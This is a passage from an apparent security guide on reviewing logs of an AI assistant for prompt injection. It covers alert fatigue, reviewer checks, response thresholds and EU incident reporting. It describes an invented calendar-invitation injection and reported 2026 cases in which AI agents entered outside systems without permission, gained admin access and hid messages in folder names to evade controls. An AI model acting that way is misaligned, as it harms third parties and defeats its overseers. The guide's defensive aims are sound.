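### Alert fatigue

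Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they judge a long stream of mostly false alarms. Security teams know it well. TechSpective (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute study in which the average organisation had 4,330 security alerts a day and seven people to handle them, who investigated 37%. Each person therefore investigated about 229 alerts a day, which allows two minutes per alert over eight hours without breaks. If each alert took ten minutes, a firm with 4,500 a day would need nearly 94 analysts, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). Companies that sell AI tools for security teams have a commercial interest in such numbers. One of them, Crogl, commissioned the Ponemon study, and TandemTrace sponsored the SANS paper.

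Hospitals have the same problem. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites research that found that between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and that responses to real emergencies were measurably slower as a result. The invented firm's false flag rate of 95% is within that range.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) mentions a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which security staff didn't regard false alarms as a main problem. They complained more about managers who cared about metrics while analysts needed usable tools. A firm that rewards its analyst for clearing 838 flags by Monday could end up with flags that were cleared but not carefully reviewed.

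Most of these figures measure workload, not how much people's judgement worsens. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 measured judgement more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a general study of coding with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

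Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the 13.6% is probably too low for an employee guarding real files. It still suggests that the firm's 231 approvals are weak evidence that the mails were safe.

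Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a person reviewing a weekly report is still more likely to give considered answers if it requires two substantial decisions rather than 200 ticks.

### Automation bias

Even an attentive reviewer can accept a machine's conclusions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't point it out. A weekly report makes the second error more likely because it directs the reader's attention.

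Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows how such oversights happen. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, although they checked more than the required minimum in 65 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, the participant produced a result that revealed the fault but didn't notice it. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed. "Find out what the search returned" is therefore a better instruction than "Check the report", because it names the evidence that would settle the matter.

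Estimates of how often people follow wrong advice vary by group. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make reversals of correct judgements more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that, on easy identification tasks, cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%.

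These results agree with a review of earlier work, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. If the firm's software lets the analyst accept a suggested label with one click but requires a form to overrule it, the software encourages automation bias.

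However, an AI agent can sway experts too. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic in which 50 experienced analysts evaluated a fictional farm-advice programme with an AI agent's help. For each of four choices of method, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and told the agent to argue for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments, and 15% said where they had got them.

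Because both options were reasonable, following the agent wasn't a mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect on the final recommendation was much weaker and, in the main analysis, not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It also describes a study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which the AI gave deliberately wrong hints. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers hardly helped.

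Having people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but it may not be enough. In the Anthropic experiment, analysts who had already stated a preference still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6% where it agreed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a long-running study of a working security centre that recommends giving analysts evidence instead of recommendations. The invented firm can do both by first showing the analyst the text and the agent's actions, then revealing the model's suggested label only after the analyst has chosen one.

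### Manual approval against auto mode

In a comparison from the same Anthropic article, software seems better than people at preventing harmful actions. Among Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier makes the decisions.

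Anthropic started with sessions its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

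The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions may well be flagged more often, because they tend to run longer and so contain more actions, but Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

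Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode didn't become the default for some plans until August. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users were already doing this in the spring, the manual group contained more of the tasks in which an agent can delete a live database.

In some of the "manual" sessions, perhaps nobody saw the harmful command before it ran, because by June about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The article also doesn't report the number of sessions or any check of the model's grades against human ones. If the figures were 8 of 127 sessions and 3 of 125, for example, chance could easily explain the difference.

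The comparison is at most weak evidence that manual approval, as people practise it, is no safer than auto mode. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, because people and the classifier judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of them. Neither result applies directly to a weekly review, where the reader has set time aside and isn't in the middle of another job.

### Checking the reviewers

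Because confidence is a poor guide, the firm has to measure what its reviewers catch. The most direct way is to plant findings in a copy of the review queue, such as a trace in which the assistant sends a contract to a stranger, or a figure that doesn't match its query. Planted findings differ from seeded tests, which check the detector rather than the reviewers. Someone other than the reviewers keeps a list of the planted items and removes them before anyone counts the week's attacks.

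With four planted findings a week, the firm would have 40 after ten weeks. If the reviewers caught 34, their catch rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 94%. The firm should tell the reviewers which ones they missed. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of the first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they found and fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the next three, though practice may account for some of that. Participants also did better immediately after a visible failure (12 of 24) than when a correct result had come in between (1 of 11). The second group had only six people, but the difference is a reason to plant a few findings every week rather than 40 once a year.

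A second person should also label a sample of the flags without seeing the first person's answers. Simple agreement is misleading here because nearly all flags are harmless. Suppose two reviewers label the same 100 flags, each marks five as injections, and they have three of those in common. They agree on 96 of the 100. But a reviewer who marked everything harmless without reading it would agree with either of them on 95. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

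κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so κ = (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.58. The reviewer who read nothing has a κ of 0. Dissanayake and colleagues, who coded participants' messages in this way, agreed in 75% of cases, with a weighted κ of 0.632. Weighted κ treats near misses more leniently. The four disputed flags are more useful than the score, because discussing them usually reveals a rule that nobody had written down.

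The easiest check on a review is how long it took. If the log shows that the analyst labelled 190 groups in 40 minutes, at under 13 seconds each, the work was too fast to be careful, and there is no need to calculate kappa to measure agreement. A long review time is weaker evidence that the work was careful. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the faults they found. Once a manager sets a target for review time, people will also leave the report open while they are away from it.

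Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a study that used two other measures, both of the quality of analysts' work: how many of the expected steps they completed and how much they wrote down. Anthropic's proposals for measuring oversight, summarised in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, include the time until somebody reviews an agent's activity. The invented firm could record that time for each finding at no extra cost.

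### How much to leave to models

The main reason to give models more of the review is volume. A person would need 582 hours to read all 5,820 logged sessions at six minutes each, while a model could read them overnight. Inc. Russia reports Anthropic's estimate that even its non-technical employees would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Models also don't get tired, and auto mode's block rate stayed level however long the session lasted. *CORTEX* (2025) cites systems that close harmless alerts automatically, with reports of meaningful savings and few missed attacks. One of them, AACT, learned by imitating analysts' past decisions, so it may have learned their blind spots too.

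Having a person approve whatever the software lets through, which is the usual compromise, would also have stopped few additional planted commands. The human testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding their approval to the classifier would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, hostile text can manipulate a model that reads it into marking an attack as harmless, whereas even a tired analyst wouldn't do so because the attacker told them to. Models may also have a form of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that audit code rely too heavily on a scanner's assurances. If they do, a model would be a poor second opinion on the detector. People may also stop checking the model. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of security centres use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined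 workflow, and the usual result is confident, well-formatted output that nobody challenges.

Rao and colleagues' workshops did not settle the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring. For a weekly report, a model should read every trace and send suspicious ones to a person, because this can only add to what the person would otherwise see. The model shouldn't be able to close a finding or remove anything from the random samples, which are the only way to discover what it misses. If those samples and the planted findings showed for some months that the model was better at labelling flags, the firm could reasonably hand over most of those eight hours to it. The risk owner, who is accountable for the decision, would still decide whether the assistant may keep reading outside invitations.

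### Daily, weekly or after an event

The invitation attack happened on Thursday morning, and the report arrived on Monday at noon. If nobody had looked before then, the assistant would have kept reading outside invitations for four more days.

| Review | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After an event, within minutes or hours | An action completed for an attacker, an attempt to send data out, a failed detector | Misses any attack that raises no alarm |
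| Daily, for about 15 minutes | Missing logs, new tools and permissions, alerts that someone dismissed | Has too few attempts to show a trend |
| Weekly, as budgeted above | Campaigns, random samples, approvals, open findings, decisions | Can come a week too late |

A full review every day would take more work than it is worth. The firm confirms five or six attempts a day, so a day with ten would mean little. Reviewers would also have to re-examine the same newsletter whenever copies arrived on different days, so grouping copies would save less work. Reviewing only after events takes less work, but it limits reviewers to what the detectors flag, so they would never see an attack that every detector missed.

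The best arrangement for the invented firm is to combine alerts, a daily check and a full weekly review. A firm whose agent reads a few hundred items a week could do the full review monthly if it keeps the alerts and the daily check. A firm that lets an agent make payments should probably examine completed actions every day, even if it leaves the rest for the weekly review.

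## Deciding when and how to act on a finding

The security lead and the risk owner should respond to some findings within the hour, but others mean little until several weeks of figures are available. The firm should decide in advance which types of finding fall into each group, who may act on them, and what those people may switch off.

### Findings that can't wait for the report

An unauthorised action the agent has completed needs an immediate response, because the agent may repeat it. So does a password or access key that an attacker could have read, because the attacker can then use it without the agent. A loss of logging is just as urgent, because nobody can tell what the agent is doing until logging is restored. If the invented firm's 180 unlogged sessions had all happened in one afternoon, someone should have looked into them that day.

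OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines an incident as a failure or misuse that causes an unauthorised effect, or plausibly could. It bases severity on what changed, what is still active, and whether other agents may be exposed. By this definition, the calendar invitation became an incident no later than when the assistant searched the employee's documents, even though the email was never sent. OpenAI sells agents, and the guide doesn't measure how well its procedure works. But it is right to emphasise completed effects, because the number of blocked actions doesn't measure damage.

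The number of campaigns, the approval rate and the share of flags that reviewers confirm are better judged as trends, because a single week's value could easily be due to chance.

### Why the thresholds should come first

A threshold is most useful if the firm writes it down before the report arrives. Once it arrives, its readers have reasons to find the figures acceptable: pausing the agent would annoy 400 colleagues, and a poor detector result might embarrass whoever tuned it. With a written rule, the analyst on call can also act at night without finding a manager, and an auditor can later check whether the firm followed the rule.

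*Invented example. Thresholds for the mail-and-documents assistant*

| Event | First response | Deadline | Who may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes an action for an attacker | End the session and close the route that the attack used | 1 hour | Analyst on call |
| An attacker may have read a password or key | Revoke it | 1 hour | Analyst on call |
| No log entries arrive for 10 minutes in working hours | Stop outside mail until logging returns | At once | Software |
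| The input detector fails | Hold outside content until it returns | At once | Software |
| 14 or more campaigns in a week | Read one example of each and look for a common source | 2 working days | Security lead |
| The input detector catches fewer than 90 of 100 seeded tests | Find out which type of attack it now misses | 2 working days | Security lead |

Under the fourth rule, the 310 items that reached the agent unchecked on Wednesday would have waited up to 40 minutes. The limit of 90 seeded tests allows for chance variation, since a detector that still catches 95% of such attacks would fall below it in only about 1% of weeks.

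The main objection to fixed thresholds is that attackers can exploit them. If 14 campaigns automatically paused the assistant, anyone who could write 14 different hostile emails could pause it for the whole firm. A rise in attempts should therefore lead to an investigation, not a shutdown. OpenAI similarly limits automated responses to pre-approved containment steps with clear bounds, and leaves serious or ambiguous incidents to people. The risk owner should also be able to depart from a threshold if they give a written reason.

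### Working out the limit of 14 campaigns

Suppose a usual week brings 6 campaigns. If campaigns arrive independently and at a constant average rate, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k campaigns is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

where λ is the average, here 6. Adding the chances of 0 to 13 campaigns gives about 0.996, so 14 or more should occur in about 0.4% of weeks, or once in five years. The 7 campaigns in the invented week are ordinary, since the model gives 7 or more in 39% of weeks. No limit on volume would have drawn attention to the invitation.

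Real attacks are less regular than those in the model. Counting campaigns instead of items removes the effect of identical copies, but one persistent attacker may try several unrelated templates in a week, and each will look like a separate campaign. When someone publishes a working technique, strangers copy it at the same time. A poisoned package, as in the LiteLLM case, can expose many agents within hours.

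Suppose half of all weeks are quiet, with an average of 3 campaigns, and half are busy, with an average of 9. The overall average is still 6, but about 3.7% of weeks now have 14 or more campaigns. The firm would get about two false alarms a year instead of one every five years.

The firm can check its own figures for this pattern. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. For example, if eight weeks brought 2, 3, 11, 5, 4, 12, 3 and 8 campaigns, the mean would be 6 but the sample variance would be about 15. The firm should then expect more alarms than the formula predicts.

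Raising the limit to 18 would cut false alarms in the quiet-and-busy example to about 0.3% of weeks, but it would also delay the discovery of a real increase. If the average doubled to a steady 12, the firm would reach 14 campaigns in 32% of weeks and 18 in only 6%, so the average wait for an alarm would rise from about three weeks to sixteen. Responding to an alarm takes only a few hours of reading, so the firm is better off keeping the limit at 14 and accepting two false alarms a year. After a year, the firm can drop the formula and use its own record to choose a level that it exceeded in only one or two weeks.

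### The range of responses

| Response | What it stops | Cost to staff | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a source | More content from one sender or site | Very low | Yes, at once |
| Require approval for an action | The action, if the person notices the problem | One prompt each time | Yes, at once |
| Remove a tool | Everything the agent does with that tool | Loss of one function | Yes, after checking the tool |
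| Narrow permissions | Access that most tasks don't need | Some tasks fail | Yes, at once |
| Replace credentials | Use of a stolen password or key | A short interruption | No, but the firm can issue new ones |
| Clear stored memory | Hostile text saved for later sessions | The agent forgets useful details | Only from a copy |
| Pause the agent | Everything the agent does | About 6,000 sessions a week | Yes, once it is safe |

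OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected, so that useful work can continue. In the first hour, however, nobody may know how far an attack reached. The firm is then safer starting with a broader step that it can easily undo, and narrowing it as the facts become clear.

The responses that take the least work are also the easiest to get around. The fake newsletter came from three addresses, and if those had been blocked, its sender could presumably have used a fourth. Approvals depend on people who accept almost everything, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a prompt people click through may create only an illusion of oversight. OpenAI suggests showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. A reviewer would find it much easier to refuse "Send the March contract to an address we have never written to" than "Allow the mail tool?"

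A tool's clean history isn't a good reason to keep it after a suspicious event. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP server whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that stole data.

Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials are separate steps. OpenAI points out that another service may still accept a token after the task that obtained it has ended, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The analyst has to do both and then check that the other systems refuse the old token.

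Blocking a sender doesn't remove text that the agent has already stored in its memory. The firm should copy the memory as evidence before clearing anything. If each entry includes the ID of the email it came from, the firm can delete only the affected entries.

Pausing the agent is the most complete response, but staff may then turn to tools that nobody monitors. The firm should therefore write down what conditions must be met before the agent resumes. OpenAI recommends this for every production deployment, along with drills that include an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

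### Which permission to remove

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple way to choose. It distinguishes three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. Data theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it.

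*Invented example. The rule applied to the mail-and-documents assistant*

| Property removed | New limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only content from trusted senders | Staff lose summaries of most outside mail |
| B | It can't open mailboxes or documents | Little of the assistant is left |
| C | It sends outside mail only to approved recipients and saves the rest as drafts | At most 240 requests a week |

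For this assistant, external communication is clearly the property to restrict. Even if each of the 240 requests to send outside mail came from a different session, the limit would affect only about 4% of logged sessions. An agent that researches public websites, by contrast, has to read untrusted pages and send requests to them, so Meta would keep it away from private data.

The invented assistant's design already met most of the rule, since employees had to approve outside mail. But they approved 96% of the requests, and the 12 standing approvals let some mail go out without a prompt. The exception for human approval is the weakest part of the rule, and Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

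The firm also has to block every route by which data can leave, not only email. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page whose address contains it. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. The invented assistant's web-search tool needs a similar limit.

Lists of approved actions can fail too. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that pre-approved commands ran malicious code. So the list of approved recipients must be stored where the agent can't change it. Even then, the list won't help if an attacker has taken over an approved recipient's mailbox.

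Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, the assistant could send mail until outside text enters the session, then lose that permission for the rest of the session. A stored note that came from outside mail would also have to count as outside text.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to limiting permissions in general, and the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. An assistant that can't send anything could still falsely tell an employee that a supplier has a new bank account, and she might make the payment herself.

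### The calendar invitation, from alert to closure

*Invented example. Handling the invitation*

| Date | Event | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 November, 09:14 | Refuses the mail and raises an alert | Action check |
| The same day, 09:40 | Ends the session and blocks the sender | Analyst on call |
| Monday 16 November | Reads the trace and the search results | Security lead |
| Tuesday 17 November | Checks memory and web requests, and looks for other copies | Analyst |
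| Wednesday 18 November | Decides to withhold the text of outside invitations | Risk owner |
| Friday 20 November | Decides to limit outside mail to approved recipients | Risk owner |
| Monday 23 November | Reads the first report after the invitation change | Security lead |
| Monday 30 November | Reads the second report and closes the finding | Security lead |

The firm had no written thresholds when the alert arrived. The analyst could block one sender, but she didn't know whether she could turn off outside invitations for everybody, so the assistant kept reading them until Wednesday evening. The firm adopted the thresholds above because of this delay. The first would have let her close the route on Thursday morning.

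The trace linked the invitation to the refused mail and to the document search, which had returned 14 documents, including two contracts. The analyst found no sign that text from the documents had entered the assistant's memory or a web request.

She found two more copies of the invitation in other employees' calendars and deleted them. The assistant hadn't opened them in any logged session. It could have opened them in one of the 180 unlogged sessions, so she also compared the mail server's list of messages from the assistant's account with the log. Every message matched. This makes a leak by mail unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a leak by another route in those sessions.

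The risk owner chose to have the calendar tool pass on only the start time, end time and sender's address of outside invitations, rather than stop the assistant from reading them. Employees can still ask what meetings they have, and an attacker has almost no room to write an instruction. The head of IT made the change and the analyst tested it, so nobody approved their own work.

The firm then added ten seeded tests a week. Each was a harmless calendar invitation from an outside sender, with an instruction in its description for the assistant to search for a dummy file. Fixed code handles every invitation of one kind in the same way, so repeating one test ten times would reveal little. The analyst therefore used several kinds, including new invitations, updates to existing ones and calendar files attached to emails.

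The report of 23 November showed that the change had withheld the text in only eight of the ten tests. The other two tests used attached calendar files, which the mail tool opened without going through the calendar tool. IT extended the rule to attachments, and the next report showed that the text was withheld in all ten. Both reports gave the number of real outside invitations handled, because a calendar tool that had stopped working would also pass the tests. The lack of hostile invitations in either week was not evidence that the fix worked, since the firm had found only one in the week of the attack.

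The recipient limit took effect on 23 November and had to be tested separately. The analyst switched off the invitation fix in an isolated copy of the assistant and gave the copy the original invitation 50 times. The copy obeyed the invitation 20 times, and the new limit blocked all 20 emails to outside recipients.

The closing entry records the remaining risk. A similar instruction in an ordinary email could still make the assistant search documents, but the assistant couldn't email the results to a stranger. The risk owner accepted this risk until the next quarterly review.

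### When a finding must leave the firm

The firm found no sign that data had left, so it had no known leak to report to customers. If the two contracts had gone out, the law might have required action within days. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, an organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If an analyst had recognised such a leak on Thursday at 09:40, the firm would have had until Sunday at 09:40, so Monday's report would have come too late. Customer contracts may set shorter deadlines and also cover business secrets.

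The firm should tell the model's supplier about the attack even though nothing leaked, because other customers may face the same text. It can send the invitation, the model's version and the sequence of tool calls, but should leave out the 14 documents. The supplier may have its own reporting deadlines, because some rules are aimed at the companies that develop the models. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, with updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved. According to Help Net Security, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incidents with frontier models, and California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline.

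The EU AI Act adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

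Article 73 sets the general rule for reporting by providers. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have at most 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure. If a deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer.

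These duties start on different dates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on the same postponed dates as the logging rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. Article 73 wasn't postponed. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, everything without a special date has applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists Article 73 as applicable to providers of AI in regulated products from that day. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until they apply. The amended Article 113 doesn't settle the question.

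Under the amending law, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, high-risk systems already in use before the new dates generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law also means that a company that develops both the model and the system built on it will usually report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A separate firm that only uses the system still deals with its national authority.

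The European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025, but judging by public announcements up to October 2026, it hasn't published a final version. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of a possible incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The assistant's document search would be unexpected behaviour, but without one of the listed harms it wouldn't be a serious incident. Spain's AI supervisor has its own reporting guide, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

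Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system and one event, although harm can build up through many interactions between systems. The objection also applies to prompt injection. If one campaign took a few documents from each of fifty firms, every firm might judge its own loss too small to report. It can also be unclear whether the law covers a large incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

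The invented firm would probably come under Article 26 only if managers began using the assistant to rank job applicants. The firm might then also be the provider, because the Act's definition includes an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The firm should settle both questions with a lawyer before an incident and add the relevant authority's contact details to its list of thresholds.

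## What reports cannot show

A firm could follow every step described so far and still learn of an attack too late, or never. Three incidents from 2026 show how long discovery can take, even at companies that build the models.

### Three breaches and when people noticed them

In each incident, a company's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. Most of the dates come from three sources: OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; Anthropic's disclosures about its tests; and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on emails a minister released to the Australian parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement in Australia.

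| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | How | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Review of old agent runs | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI found its own part in it on 20 July | Hugging Face's own detection; at OpenAI, an alert about other activity | By Hugging Face on 16 July, by OpenAI on 21 July |
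| Claude models enter outside companies' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Search of stored transcripts | 30 July |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network. Its staff linked that activity to the breach a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

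In none of these cases did an outside attacker hide an instruction in an email or web page, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so the cases don't show how often injections succeed or how well an injection detector works. They do show how long people can take to notice an agent doing something nobody asked for, which depends on the same logs and alerts whatever the cause. The Hugging Face attack was also partly similar to an indirect injection, because OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the reasons its models strayed from their goal.

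### Delay

The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got into the Medicare portal. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days in total rather than 83 because it dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

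The email went to a public inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day, and they found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. At the invented firm, the alarm at noon on Monday would go off if a report hadn't arrived, but not if it had arrived and nobody had opened it.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. On 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI took the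 service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

A weekly report could have helped with this kind of delay. Six Mondays passed between the first sign and the attack, and a list of open findings might have shown one reader all three events. But somebody would still have had to judge the events serious enough to stop the tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the importance of the message board at the time.

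One published figure suggests that slow discovery is common with prompt injection too. According to Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, about two thirds of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours. Kelly attributes the figure to a report of 1 April 2026 from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that publishes security benchmarks. Kelly describes the report's data as industry threat intelligence from the last quarter of 2025, but explicitly links that source only to another figure, a rise of about 340% in documented attempts.

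Kelly's figure for detection time can't be used as a benchmark because he doesn't say how many attacks it covers, which organisations they affected or how they were timed. It may also leave out undiscovered attacks, which would make detection look faster than it is. The article is also inconsistent about the source of a similar figure. It attributes the claim that about two thirds of firms lack prompt filters to a VentureBeat survey of 100 people in one place and to CIS in another.

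The CIS figure of 72 hours is plausible for firms that depend on weekly reviews. The invented report covers Monday to Sunday and arrives at noon the next day. If attacks are spread evenly through the week and nobody notices them earlier, each one will be between 12 hours and 7.5 days old when the report arrives. The average age will be four days, and 64% of the attacks will be more than 72 hours old. A weekly schedule alone could therefore produce a delay similar to the CIS figure, though this calculation doesn't confirm it.

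### Gaps in coverage

The invented firm's 97% coverage is a share of the known sessions of one known agent. If an employee connected a different assistant to the company mailbox, its sessions would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage would still be 97%.

OpenAI had a gap of this kind. It monitored some agents' written reasoning, but mainly in internal coding work, and the attack on Hugging Face began in research tests. The alerts it received were about side effects, such as the network scan, a crashed service and unusual requests to an identity system. An agent that caused no such side effects could have gone unnoticed for much longer, as the Medicare agent did.

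A report can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. OpenAI describes outside evaluations in which a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a person familiar with similar cases says instead that the testers had wanted internet access, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected something different. A deployer should therefore test each boundary by trying to cross it, rather than copy the report entry from a settings page.

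Old logs can reveal behaviour that live controls missed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching stored transcripts. OpenAI also reread training records and found that one of the runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack had shown a growing tendency to probe systems outside its task. After the calendar invitation, the invented firm could search its stored text for similar earlier invitations. It deletes ordinary text after 90 days, so if it took 83 days to recognise an attack, it would have only a week left to search the text from the day of the attack.

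Retrospective searches also have gaps. Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but were still missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. The three of them could not read all of this material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

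### Harm from ordinary steps

Some attacks consist entirely of actions that the agent is allowed to take. OpenAI's agents exchanged many of their messages by creating folders in Artifactory and using the message as the folder's name. Wijk and colleagues explain that this needed only the permissions for installing packages, so no control blocked it.

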